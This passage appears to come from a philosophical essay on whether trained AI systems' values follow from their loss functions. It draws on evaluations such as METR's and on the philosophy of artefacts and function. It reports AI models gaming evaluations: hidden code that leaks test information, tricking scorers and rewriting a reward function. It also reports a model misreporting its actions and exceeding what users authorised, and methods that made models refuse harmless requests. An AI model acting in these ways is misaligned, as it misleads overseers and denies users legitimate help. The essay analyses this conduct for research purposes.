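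Some recent models seem very attentive to how evaluators score them. In June 2026, the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon of two hours means that a model succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it had to pass.

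The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. Counting them as failures gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because doing so removed all the data for several of the most important long tasks. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

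Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI agents involved in hacking the company Hugging Face in July spent days trying to trick the scorer of their evaluation.

Such a model's goal is much harder to identify. The model might be aiming for a high score, or it might just have learned tricks that used to earn rewards. Both would lead to the same behaviour in many tests, but the behaviour should differ when the model is sure that nobody is grading it.

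| What the model pursues | When it can fool a grader | When it is sure that there is no grader |
|---|---|---|
| The task as intended | Does the task | Does the task |
| A high score | Cheats if that is easier | Has no reason to do the task or cheat |
| Habits that earned reward | Uses its old tricks | Still uses its old tricks |

METR's results belong in the middle column. They are good evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was not simply pursuing the task as intended, but they can't distinguish between the other two rows. They also don't test Turner's definition, which requires a choice between reward without the task and the task without reward. A model that cheats on a problem it can't otherwise solve has not faced that choice. METR also believes that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often models cheat, which suggests at least part of the behaviour is a response to the setting.

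The right-hand column would be more informative but is difficult to test, because researchers can't easily convince a model that nobody will grade its work. METR, for example, saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment. Stated motives don't settle the question either. A model that writes that it should do something "to get a higher reward" may want reward, or may be using the phrase loosely to mean doing well.

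An experiment at Anthropic looked for something closer to Turner's definition. Researchers trained a Claude model on tasks meant to lead it gradually towards rewriting its own reward function, and the model rewrote it in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. That fits Turner's prediction, but the experiment dates from 2024, and a model that doesn't rewrite its reward function could still care about its score.

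Under the operational definition of values, a goal differs from a strategy in how wide a range of behaviour it explains. A model that consistently ranks cheating above honest failure has a preference, whatever the cause. If it has this preference only in coding tests, it would be misleading to call a high score its goal. If it also flatters users, hides its mistakes and changes its behaviour whenever the grader changes, the goal of a high score explains its behaviour better than a collection of separate habits does.

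A model that wanted a high score above everything else would support structural derivation only in a trivial sense. Suppose designers train one such system to play chess and another to answer customers' complaints. Both end up wanting to satisfy whatever is grading them, and either reward would have produced that value. The chess reward helps predict the first system's moves while that reward is in use, but when somebody else starts grading, the system's behaviour depends on the new grader and on how well the system can guess what that grader wants.

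A system could instead become attached to the particular rule it was trained on, and keep following that rule after its designers replaced it. This would fit structural derivation better, but cheating on a new test is not evidence of such attachment.

### Setting values on purpose

To get the values they aim for, developers can write down the character they want and train a model to show it, without needing the model to want reward. In Anthropic's constitutional training, first published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles. A model then uses such principles to judge which of two answers is better, and those judgments supply the reward. The chosen values enter through the written principles and the judgments, since every loss formula could stay the same if a developer replaced the principles with their opposites.

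Writing the principles doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them everywhere. Anthropic describes a March 2026 study that searches for kinds of user requests that reliably lead a model to violate its intended character.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, provide broader evidence that developers can deliberately change how a model behaves. They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and power-seeking, in small open models. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single processor and received its scores, then kept trying for up to 48 hours. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

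Each failure had three to five benchmarks. If the untrained model scored 0.4 on a benchmark and the trained one 0.7, the method had closed half of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which favours methods that work on every benchmark. Closing 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another gives 40%, less than the 50% from closing half on both. A method got no credit if it failed to improve even one of the benchmarks, and the researchers disqualified it if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

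The agents made progress on all ten failures, and Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. In every case, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also mostly did better in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

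Changing how a model trains can therefore change values that people care about, often in the intended direction. Chen and colleagues report that, when they restricted the objective or the data in one run, the objective was what mattered. This is evidence that a model's values depend causally on its training. But the value being taught need not appear in the loss formula. One of the methods for reducing deception used ordinary cross-entropy on the answers, and its training data paired prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model learned to affirm the true statement and correct the false one, so that its agreement would depend on whether the statement was true rather than on the pressure in the prompt.

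The researchers also tried the approach on a much larger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 did the work, and it could create training data but could not invent new training methods. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. These scores cover only the ten failures, and the researchers did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

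### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A month later, OpenAI had much less success with a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour in the model than in its predecessor. In some tests, GPT-6.1 Astra gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to exceed what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had not quite met the company's standards in these respects.

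The model misreported its own actions, which OpenAI presumably did not want, but its values may still have matched its training objective. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing complex tasks instead of stopping early, which OpenAI calls laziness. The article also reports that Jain described balancing persistence with staying within bounds as difficult. If training rewarded finished tasks and rarely penalised unauthorised steps, the model may have learned just what the reward favoured. That would be misspecification, and evidence that the objective had a strong effect. If training did penalise those steps and the model still took them in new situations, goal misgeneralisation would be a better explanation.

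OpenAI had not identified the cause of the deceptive behaviour when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to investigate, keep the same base model, and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. The plan makes sense if a developer can change a model's values by changing its rewards. But the people who knew the most about the original rewards had to test the finished model to find out what they had produced.

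### Control without prediction

To steer a model by trial and correction, developers need a pipeline they can adjust, some setting that produces the values they want, and tests that can detect those values. They don't need to work out the values from the loss. Similarly, someone can tune a radio by turning the dial and listening, without knowing the station's frequency.

Developers may test models even if they can predict them, just as engineers test bridges whose behaviour they can calculate quite well. Better evidence comes from cases where people had to choose a method in advance. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours to design a training method for one of the failures, but didn't let them try it out. For three of the seven failures the researchers addressed, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and improved it on every benchmark.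 The best automated method did better than the human ideas on all seven.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the human researchers, because the agents could learn from their results and the best of about 150 noisy scores will be somewhat inflated. But the unfairness is relevant to the question of prediction, because experts who knew the model, the benchmarks and the literature often couldn't choose an objective and data that would work the first time. Repeated testing seems to have given the agents much of the knowledge those experts lacked.

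Chen and colleagues conclude that how well a method generalises depends on the choice of benchmark and is hard to predict without running the experiment. When the agents tried to reduce prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, they received scores from only one benchmark. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 11.9% on the other. Three teams working on jailbreaks, each using a different benchmark, also found methods that barely carried over to the other benchmarks. Some methods raised the score by making the model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

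The results on larger models give some support to design. If the same method works on a model several times the size, its effect is stable in Woodward's sense, and developers could learn to rely on it as they rely on other engineering rules. But these results are for a whole recipe, including its data, and somebody had to discover by experiment that it worked. Chen and colleagues suggest training forecasters to predict whether an intervention will work before anyone runs it. If such forecasters succeeded, they would show that values can be predicted from a training pipeline, which is more useful than structural derivation and doesn't require it.

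Steering also depends on tests that can distinguish good values from good behaviour under test. A reward-seeking model could treat each round of testing as another grader to satisfy, and improve each time without coming to want what its developers want. Some of the automated researchers tried to game their scores. A monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 attempts as cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier result. METR found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to detect it. METR says it could become more worried if it saw much less misbehaviour in future models, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

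## Whether a designed system's purposes remain its designer's

Developers who can't predict what a system will do may still claim that its purposes are theirs. On this view, a system that pursues something unexpected is like a bridge that collapses. It has failed at the purpose people gave it, and it has no other. The view draws on old ideas about artefacts, meaning and biological function, and its best version doesn't rely on designers' intentions.

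### What a maker's intentions settle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* (1999) defines an artefact as an object that someone has intentionally made for a certain purpose. It also gives the philosopher Risto Hilpinen's condition that an artefact exists, and has some of its properties, because its author intended to make a certain kind of object. The author's description of the object is its intended character, and the properties it really has are its actual character, which is always much richer. A hammer's maker normally cares about its weight but may not care about its colour, though the hammer has a colour anyway.

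Preferences that no designer intended can still be by-products of a designer's work, like the scraps of cloth left when a tailor makes a coat. Hilpinen's condition applies to the scraps as well as the coat, because they exist only as a result of the tailor's plan. Similarly, some maze agents prefer yellow gems to red lines because somebody set out to train them to find yellow lines, so the preference depends causally on that intention. But the intention alone isn't enough to predict the preference, just as nobody could work out the shape of the scraps from the coat's pattern without also knowing the size and shape of the cloth.

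The encyclopedia separates misspecification from goal misgeneralisation by comparing, in pairs, an object's intended character, its actual character and its purpose. Suppose the manager with the litter robot wants a clean office and tries to build a robot that puts as many pieces of litter in the bin as possible.

| Do they fit? | Litter robot that tips out the bin | CoinRun agent that runs to the end |
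|---|---|---|
| Intended and actual character | Yes | No |
| Intended character and purpose | No | Yes |
| Actual character and purpose | No | Only while the coin is at the end |

The mistake with the robot was in the plan, whereas the CoinRun agent did not turn out as planned.

How much an artefact depends on someone's intentions also varies. According to the encyclopedia, the 13th-century philosopher Bonaventure distinguished four ways of making a book. A scribe copies other people's words, a compiler combines their texts, a commentator adds explanations, and an author writes mainly his own work. A developer who trains a model to imitate another company's model resembles a scribe, and one who gathers text for pretraining resembles a compiler. Even a company that writes down the principles it wants a model to follow is closer to a commentator than an author, because the model still learns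 mostly from other people's writing.

### Borrowed meaning and Dennett's robot

Someone could reply that a preference nobody intended is just a fault, and that the system's only real purposes are the intended ones. The philosopher John Searle's distinction between original and derived intentionality offers some support for this. Intentionality is the property of being about something. The word "milk" on a shopping list has derived intentionality, because it is about milk only because people use the word that way. A shopper's thought about milk has original intentionality, because it is about milk without anyone having to interpret it. Searle holds that computers have at most the derived kind, because a program can manipulate symbols correctly without understanding them. If purposes work the same way, an alarm clock's purpose is really that of whoever set it, and a trained system's purposes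 are those of the people who built or use it.

Daniel Dennett attacked the distinction in his essay "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality". One of his examples is a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. A quarter puts its coin detector into a certain state, and if a metal slug triggers the same state, the machine has made a mistake. Somebody then moves the machine to Panama and uses it to sell drinks for quarter-balboas, which also trigger that state. Accepting an American quarter would now be a mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. So far this fits Searle's view, because what the state means depends on how people use the machine.

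The essay then describes a person who wants to survive until the 25th century in a hibernation capsule and builds a robot to protect the capsule. The owner won't be awake to give advice, so the robot has to make its own plans for finding energy, avoiding dangers and dealing with other robots. The owner designs it to put the owner's survival first, but a machine flexible enough for the job could come to act against the owner's interests. For example, it might form an alliance with other robots and give up the capsule to preserve the alliance.

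Dennett argues that if the robot's purposes are derived from its owner's, then human purposes are derived too. Biologists describe bodies as survival machines, which natural selection built to carry genes into the next generation. People would then have the same relation to their genes as the robot has to its owner, and nobody would have the original intentionality that Searle attributes to human minds. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls being dumbfounded that philosophers dismissed this suggestion as too radical, because the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

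Searle's supporters can fairly reply that genes have no thoughts, so people can't have borrowed their purposes from them, whereas the robot's owner has a mind and did intend something. Dennett agrees that natural selection has no mind, but thinks a mindless process can still give rise to purposes. The two sides disagree about where meaning comes from in general, and the robot example can't resolve that.

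We can understand what the robot values without settling whether it has original purposes. Even if Searle is right that it has only its owner's purposes, we can predict that it will give up the capsule from the purpose of keeping the alliance, but not from the purpose of protecting the owner. This doesn't look like a failed attempt to protect the owner, because the robot planned competently and chose the alliance over the capsule. Whatever in the robot ranked the alliance higher is its evaluative structure, whether or not it counts as an original purpose.

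### What natural selection produced

If human purposes come from natural selection, they differ a lot from what it selected for. Selection favours traits that lead to more surviving descendants, and it produced hunger, affection and curiosity. Few people have spreading their genes as their main goal, and many who understand the biology use contraception.

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this history to argue that training will give AI systems strange and unintended aims. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, discusses squirrels, whose ancestors were more likely to survive the winter if they had a slight instinct to hide nuts. In principle, a squirrel could hoard nuts as part of a plan to pass on its genes. A squirrel with such a plan might even hoard better, since a few studies suggest that squirrels fail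 to recover more than 70% of the nuts they hide. But the plan requires a brain that understands winter, food and mating, and squirrels had to eat long before they could have evolved one. An instinct to hoard was much easier for selection to produce. Beavers similarly plug holes when they hear running water, and ignore visible leaks that researchers have made silent.

The same supplement says that selection could more easily connect the taste of sugar to an existing reward system than give people a concept of nutrition. Sweetness was a good proxy for nutrition until people learned to make sweets. Yudkowsky and Soares think that gradient descent also tends to produce whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour in the short term. A chatbot that flatters users may therefore have something like the squirrel's instinct, strengthened in training because flattery earned good ratings.

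*Human Values Are Contingent*, from If Anyone Builds It, offers a more speculative account of kindness. Early humans needed to predict one another, and the easiest way to model another person's brain was to use their own. People may wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe because imagining another person's pain uses some of the same machinery as feeling pain. This shortcut works only between similar brains. An AI that learns to predict people has no human brain to reuse, so it wouldn't acquire sympathy in the same way.

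Evolution provides good evidence against structural derivation. Squirrels, beavers and people were all selected by the same standard, leaving descendants, yet they want different things. If that standard alone settled values, all three would want the same things. A defender could reply that a forest and a river reward different behaviour, but then the environment also helps settle an animal's values.

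The comparison with natural selection is much weaker as a forecast of what AI training will produce. Natural selection shaped people's preferences only indirectly, by selecting genes that build a brain, which then learns from experience. The human genome has about three billion letters, far too few to specify each of the brain's roughly hundred trillion connections. Selection could therefore favour honesty only through genes that made people somewhat more likely to learn it. Gradient descent changes a network's connections directly, so a developer who wants an honest model can train it on examples of honesty.

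Yudkowsky and Soares accept that culture and experience also shape human values. They think Christian universalism, for example, played a part in ending most slavery. But they argue that culture had these effects on a particular kind of brain, so raising an AI like a child would not have the same result. Training can also produce a network that keeps learning, such as the one that switches levers after a run of failures, and the comparison with genes is closer for such networks.

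Developers also have foresight, which natural selection lacks. Boudry and Friederich make this point in *The Selfish Machine?* against a different evolutionary argument, by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who expects competition to select for selfish AI systems. They argue that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian. In the most Darwinian cases, small variations arise blindly and organisms inherit them only from their parents. AI developers, by contrast, predict the effects of changes, borrow ideas from competitors and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI development to domestication, in which people can select for docility. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

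Domestication gives some support to both sides of the argument. Breeders wanted docile dogs and got them. They also selected pugs for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe, which they presumably did not want. Foresight helps only with effects people anticipate or notice, and a pug's breathing is easier to notice than a preference a model shows only outside its tests.

Natural selection could not quickly retune people's tastes when sugar became cheap, but developers who notice that a chatbot flatters its users can retrain it, and work by Chen and colleagues suggests that this often helps. A language model also learns from text by people who already have the values that evolution and culture produced. It might acquire something like kindness from that text without repeating the history that led to it. Correction and human-written data make it more likely that developers can get the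 values they want, but both are additions to the objective.

### An argument from function

A better argument for derivation relies on selection itself. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because animals have hearts today as a result of what pumping did for their ancestors. Ruth Millikan and other philosophers have used this idea of function to explain what mental states represent, an approach called teleosemantics. Nicholas Shea's version also covers functions that come from learning.

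Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply the idea to language models. Training tends to keep weights that reduce the loss, as natural selection tends to keep traits that increase fitness, so the function of those weights depends on their role in reducing the loss. Mutations are random, whereas gradient descent moves the weights towards lower loss, but Goldstein and Levinstein consider this difference irrelevant because both processes make it clear what the goal is and what it would be to pursue it abnormally. They use the argument to show that language models can represent the world. A defender of derivation would add that a system's purposes are its functions, and therefore follow from the loss.

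This argument explains why the CoinRun agent seems to make a mistake when it runs past the coin, without relying on anyone's intentions. It also explains how a change of objective can change what a system is for. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a bank that trains a system to predict which borrowers will default. At first the bank gives it feedback on whether each prediction was right, and later on how much money each mistake cost.

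Suppose, for example, that the original system makes four mistakes, all of them loans to people who default, which cost $10,000 each. The retrained system makes only one such loan, but it also refuses nine people who would have repaid, at a cost of $1,000 each. It makes ten mistakes instead of four, but their total cost falls from $40,000 to $19,000. The bank might still call the output a prediction of default, but the new training has kept it because it saves money.

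In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) uses Shea's account to compare the stages of training. On that account, a behaviour succeeds when it has the kind of result that made the system likely to behave that way. Pretraining makes a model more likely to produce probable text, whereas training on human ratings can make it more likely to give true and appropriate answers. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and few people heard about it at first. A pretrained model that still answered "Warsaw" would succeed at predicting text, but a model trained on ratings for accuracy would fail if it gave the same answer.

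Reducing the loss is too general to be the purpose of any particular part of a network. Every organ helps an animal leave descendants, so biologists find out what kidneys are for by studying how kidneys in particular do so. How a part of a network helps reduce the loss depends on the data and the architecture, so two networks trained with the same loss formula can have parts with different functions.

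Companies also select among trained models by keeping the ones that customers pay for, which might make pleasing customers another of the models' functions. Cappelen and Dever list several possible sources of an AI system's purpose, including its designers' intentions, whatever promotes its own survival, and the goals of the people and the system taken together. They don't choose between these. A defender of derivation has to explain why the loss should take priority.

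### The frog and the fly

A history of selection may also fail to distinguish between a target and its proxy. A frog snaps at any small, dark, moving thing, which in the wild is usually a fly. Cappelen and Dever describe the philosopher Jerry Fodor's objection that if all and only flies are small, dark, flying things, then catching flies and catching small, dark, flying things have contributed equally to the frog's survival. Its evolutionary history therefore doesn't seem to determine which of the two the frog represents.

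Philosophers who accept teleosemantics disagree about how to describe what frogs and toads evolved to do. Goldstein and Levinstein report that for Karen Neander, a toad's perceptual states represent small, dark, moving things because the states' function is to respond to such things. According to Williams, Shea holds that the frog's task is to catch flies or nutritious objects. Frogs survived because their prey was food, not because it was small and dark.

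Shea's answer is somewhat persuasive. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the point with a toy whose holes let only small balls fall through. If all the small balls are green, only green balls reach the bottom, but the toy selects them for their size. Similarly, the reward in CoinRun came from the coin and not the end wall, so on Shea's account the agent's function is plausibly to collect coins.

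Human ratings are harder to analyse. Raters approve of helpful answers, a reward model learns from their approval to give such answers high scores, and the scores change the weights. Each of these causes helps explain why the behaviour persists, and each suggests a different function for it.

| Possible function | Helpful answer that raters like | Wrong answer that convinces raters | Nonsense that the reward model scores highly |
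|---|---|---|---|
| Being helpful | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Getting approval | Success | Success | Failure |
| Getting a high score | Success | Success | Success |

As with the engineer who labelled code, training can't distinguish between the three functions if the data contains only answers like those in the first column of results.

Even if the theory could always identify the right function, a system can have a function without valuing it. The CoinRun agent's function may be to collect coins, but it goes to the end wall when the coin is somewhere else. People who use contraception know that sex evolved for reproduction, but they don't want that result.

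A system's current values depend on what is in it now, while its functions depend on how it came to be that way. Cappelen and Dever discuss Donald Davidson's example of a creature that comes into existence by accident and matches a person molecule for molecule. On a theory that bases functions on natural selection, the creature has no functions because it has no evolutionary history. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce the same weights as a trained model, those weights would have no function because no training had selected them. The accidental model would still make the same choices as the trained one.

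A defender of Derivation could instead use the word "values" to mean functions. Derivation would then be closer to true, but much less useful. Someone who wants to know whether an AI system will act against its users gains little from learning that doing so would be a malfunction.

### Acquired preferences and inherent values

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a different reason to think that an AI system has no purposes of its own. A living thing dies unless it continually produces its own components, a process biologists call autopoiesis. Some conditions help this process and others threaten it, and Heylighen sees this difference as the origin of value. Natural selection then gave organisms what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, internal mechanisms that rule out a bad action before its consequences can kill the organism. For example,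 an animal spits out a bitter berry, which might be poisonous. Even a bacterium changes direction when it senses that food is becoming scarcer.

A language model does nothing comparable to keep itself going. If the electricity fails, it stops, and data centre staff have to restore the supply. It produces answers for people, who also supply its goals in their prompts. Heylighen concludes that AI systems have acquired preferences but no inherent values. He also argues that they have no reason to want to dominate or exterminate people, because natural selection produced such desires in organisms that had to compete for resources.

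Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences and grants that AI systems have values in that sense, so his argument is about whose values they are, not what they contain. The model trained on stories about generous merchants and the one trained on stories about cruel merchants favour opposite endings. Neither maintains itself, so both have only acquired preferences, and the lack of self-maintenance can't explain why those preferences differ.

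In the reverse case, an engineer gives a translation model a bank account, and the model has to rent its own servers with the fees it earns. Its survival would then depend on its own actions, but it could still prefer the same translations as before. Heylighen would probably not accept this as self-maintenance, since he thinks that even a robot that needs to recharge its batteries lacks the vulnerability of a living body. But the more a system has to do to survive, the more reason there is to call its values its own, and the strength of that reason can change while the system's preferences stay much the same.

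To reassure people about AI systems, Heylighen therefore also has to show that the preferences these systems acquire will be good. He argues that authors mostly express views their readers find morally acceptable, so a model trained on their text will complete "Killing innocent people is" with something like "morally wrong". This is plausible for many ordinary questions. But people also write crime novels, and pretrained models can continue those. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o gave vile answers to unrelated questions, and this did not require a survival instinct.

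Heylighen accepts that models can do harm while pursuing goals users give them. An assistant trying to save a user's job, for instance, might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, so he thinks developers need to train models to refuse such steps.

He also argues that knowledge and values can't be separated as neatly as people often assume. A chess player with about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns has 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences to consider, so any real intelligence needs some sense of what is worth considering. Language models learn this from the same text that gives them human values. If he is right, a loss function doesn't install a goal in an otherwise neutral intelligence. But a sense of what is worth considering doesn't have to include human ethics. Chess programs that learn only by playing find relevant moves without acquiring any moral views.

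### Ends imposed from outside

Aristotle distinguished things that have ends by nature from things that get their ends from people. An acorn grows into an oak because of what it is, whereas a bed is for sleeping on because of how people make and use it. If the bed burns, that is because it is wood, not because it is a bed. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) treats advanced AI systems as complex artefacts whose ends people impose through design, training and deployment.

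Fourie argues that an AI system can have ends its designers did not choose. Aristotle noticed that some things are necessary only if an end is to be achieved, and he called this hypothetical necessity. For example, a saw has to be made of something hard if it is to cut wood. In the same way, an AI system with a long task may need computing power and may need to stay switched on, so it may pursue these as instrumental goals, which are goals that serve a further end. These goals follow from the end the designers imposed and the circumstances in which the system works, but the designers need not have intended them.

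Fourie adds that some behaviour arises by accident rather than from the imposed end, when a training method, a user's input and a piece of infrastructure interact in a way nobody planned. There may also be several imposed ends, because a model runs on hardware, forms part of a service and operates within an institution, and the people responsible for each may want different things from it. Fourie concludes that people should expect to manage instrumental goals, and that technical fixes alone are unlikely to eliminate them.

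If training imposes ends, it imposed going right on the CoinRun agent, even though the designers wanted it to collect coins. Calling an end "imposed" therefore doesn't establish that the designers intended it. The Aristotelian account explains how an artefact's ends differ from an oak's, but not what any particular artefact's ends are.

Wolfhart Totschnig's "Fully Autonomous AI" (2020) questions whether an AI system's goals must come from outside. In robotics, an autonomous machine is usually one that pursues a fixed goal without human guidance. Philosophers tend to mean something stronger by autonomy, the ability to choose one's own goals. Totschnig argues that a general AI might well modify its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. Many writers on advanced AI think a machine could not rationally do this, because changing the goal would make the machine less likely to achieve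 it. Totschnig objects that their view relies on questionable assumptions about goals and values.

Suppose designers tell a system to carry out the will of the gods, and it comes to believe that there are no gods. It can't continue as before, and the instruction doesn't determine what it should do instead. Two systems with the same instruction could respond differently, perhaps because they had learned different things about why people worship. Even a goal taken directly from a system's designers can therefore develop into something they never considered.

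This argument shows only that a capable system could revise its goals, and it might revise them as its designers would have wanted. It can also be hard to tell whether a system has changed its goal or come to understand the old one better. The argument applies only to systems that can reflect on their goals, so it doesn't cover the agent that runs past a coin, which never decided to stop pursuing coins.

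### Origin, content and ownership

A doctor's daughter might become a doctor because her mother talked about medicine at dinner. Her ambition came partly from her mother and is much the same as her mother's, but it is her own. Her brother heard the same conversations and came to hate hospitals. His dislike also came partly from their mother, who doesn't share it. A temporary receptionist at the mother's practice books appointments because she asked him to, but he doesn't care whether anybody gets treated.

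A designed system's purpose raises three separate questions: where it came from, whether its content is what the designer wanted, and whose purpose it is.

| Purpose | Came from | As that person wanted? | Whose is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter's wish to practise medicine | Partly her mother | Yes | The daughter's |
| Son's wish to avoid hospitals | Partly his mother | No | The son's |
| Receptionist's booking of appointments | The doctor | Yes | The doctor's |
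| CoinRun agent's tendency to go right | Reward, levels and the rest of training | No | Disputed |
| A model's honesty, if developers trained for it and succeeded | Training and pretraining text | Yes | Disputed |

Inferring a system's values from its loss function means inferring what its purposes are from where they came from. The example of the doctor's children shows why this is risky even when the origin is well known. Searle and Heylighen are mainly concerned with whose purposes they are, and settling that would not help with the inference. Whether the CoinRun agent's purposes belong to its designers or to the agent itself, it still runs past the coin, and a different reward could have made it seek something else.

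Whether a system's purposes are its own also matters for other reasons, such as whether an AI system could have interests that people ought to respect. It is a separate question from who is responsible for what the system does. In many places, a dog's owner is legally liable when the dog bites a visitor, even if the owner never wanted it to bite anyone. Developers could likewise be responsible for what a system does when it pursues purposes they neither intended nor share.
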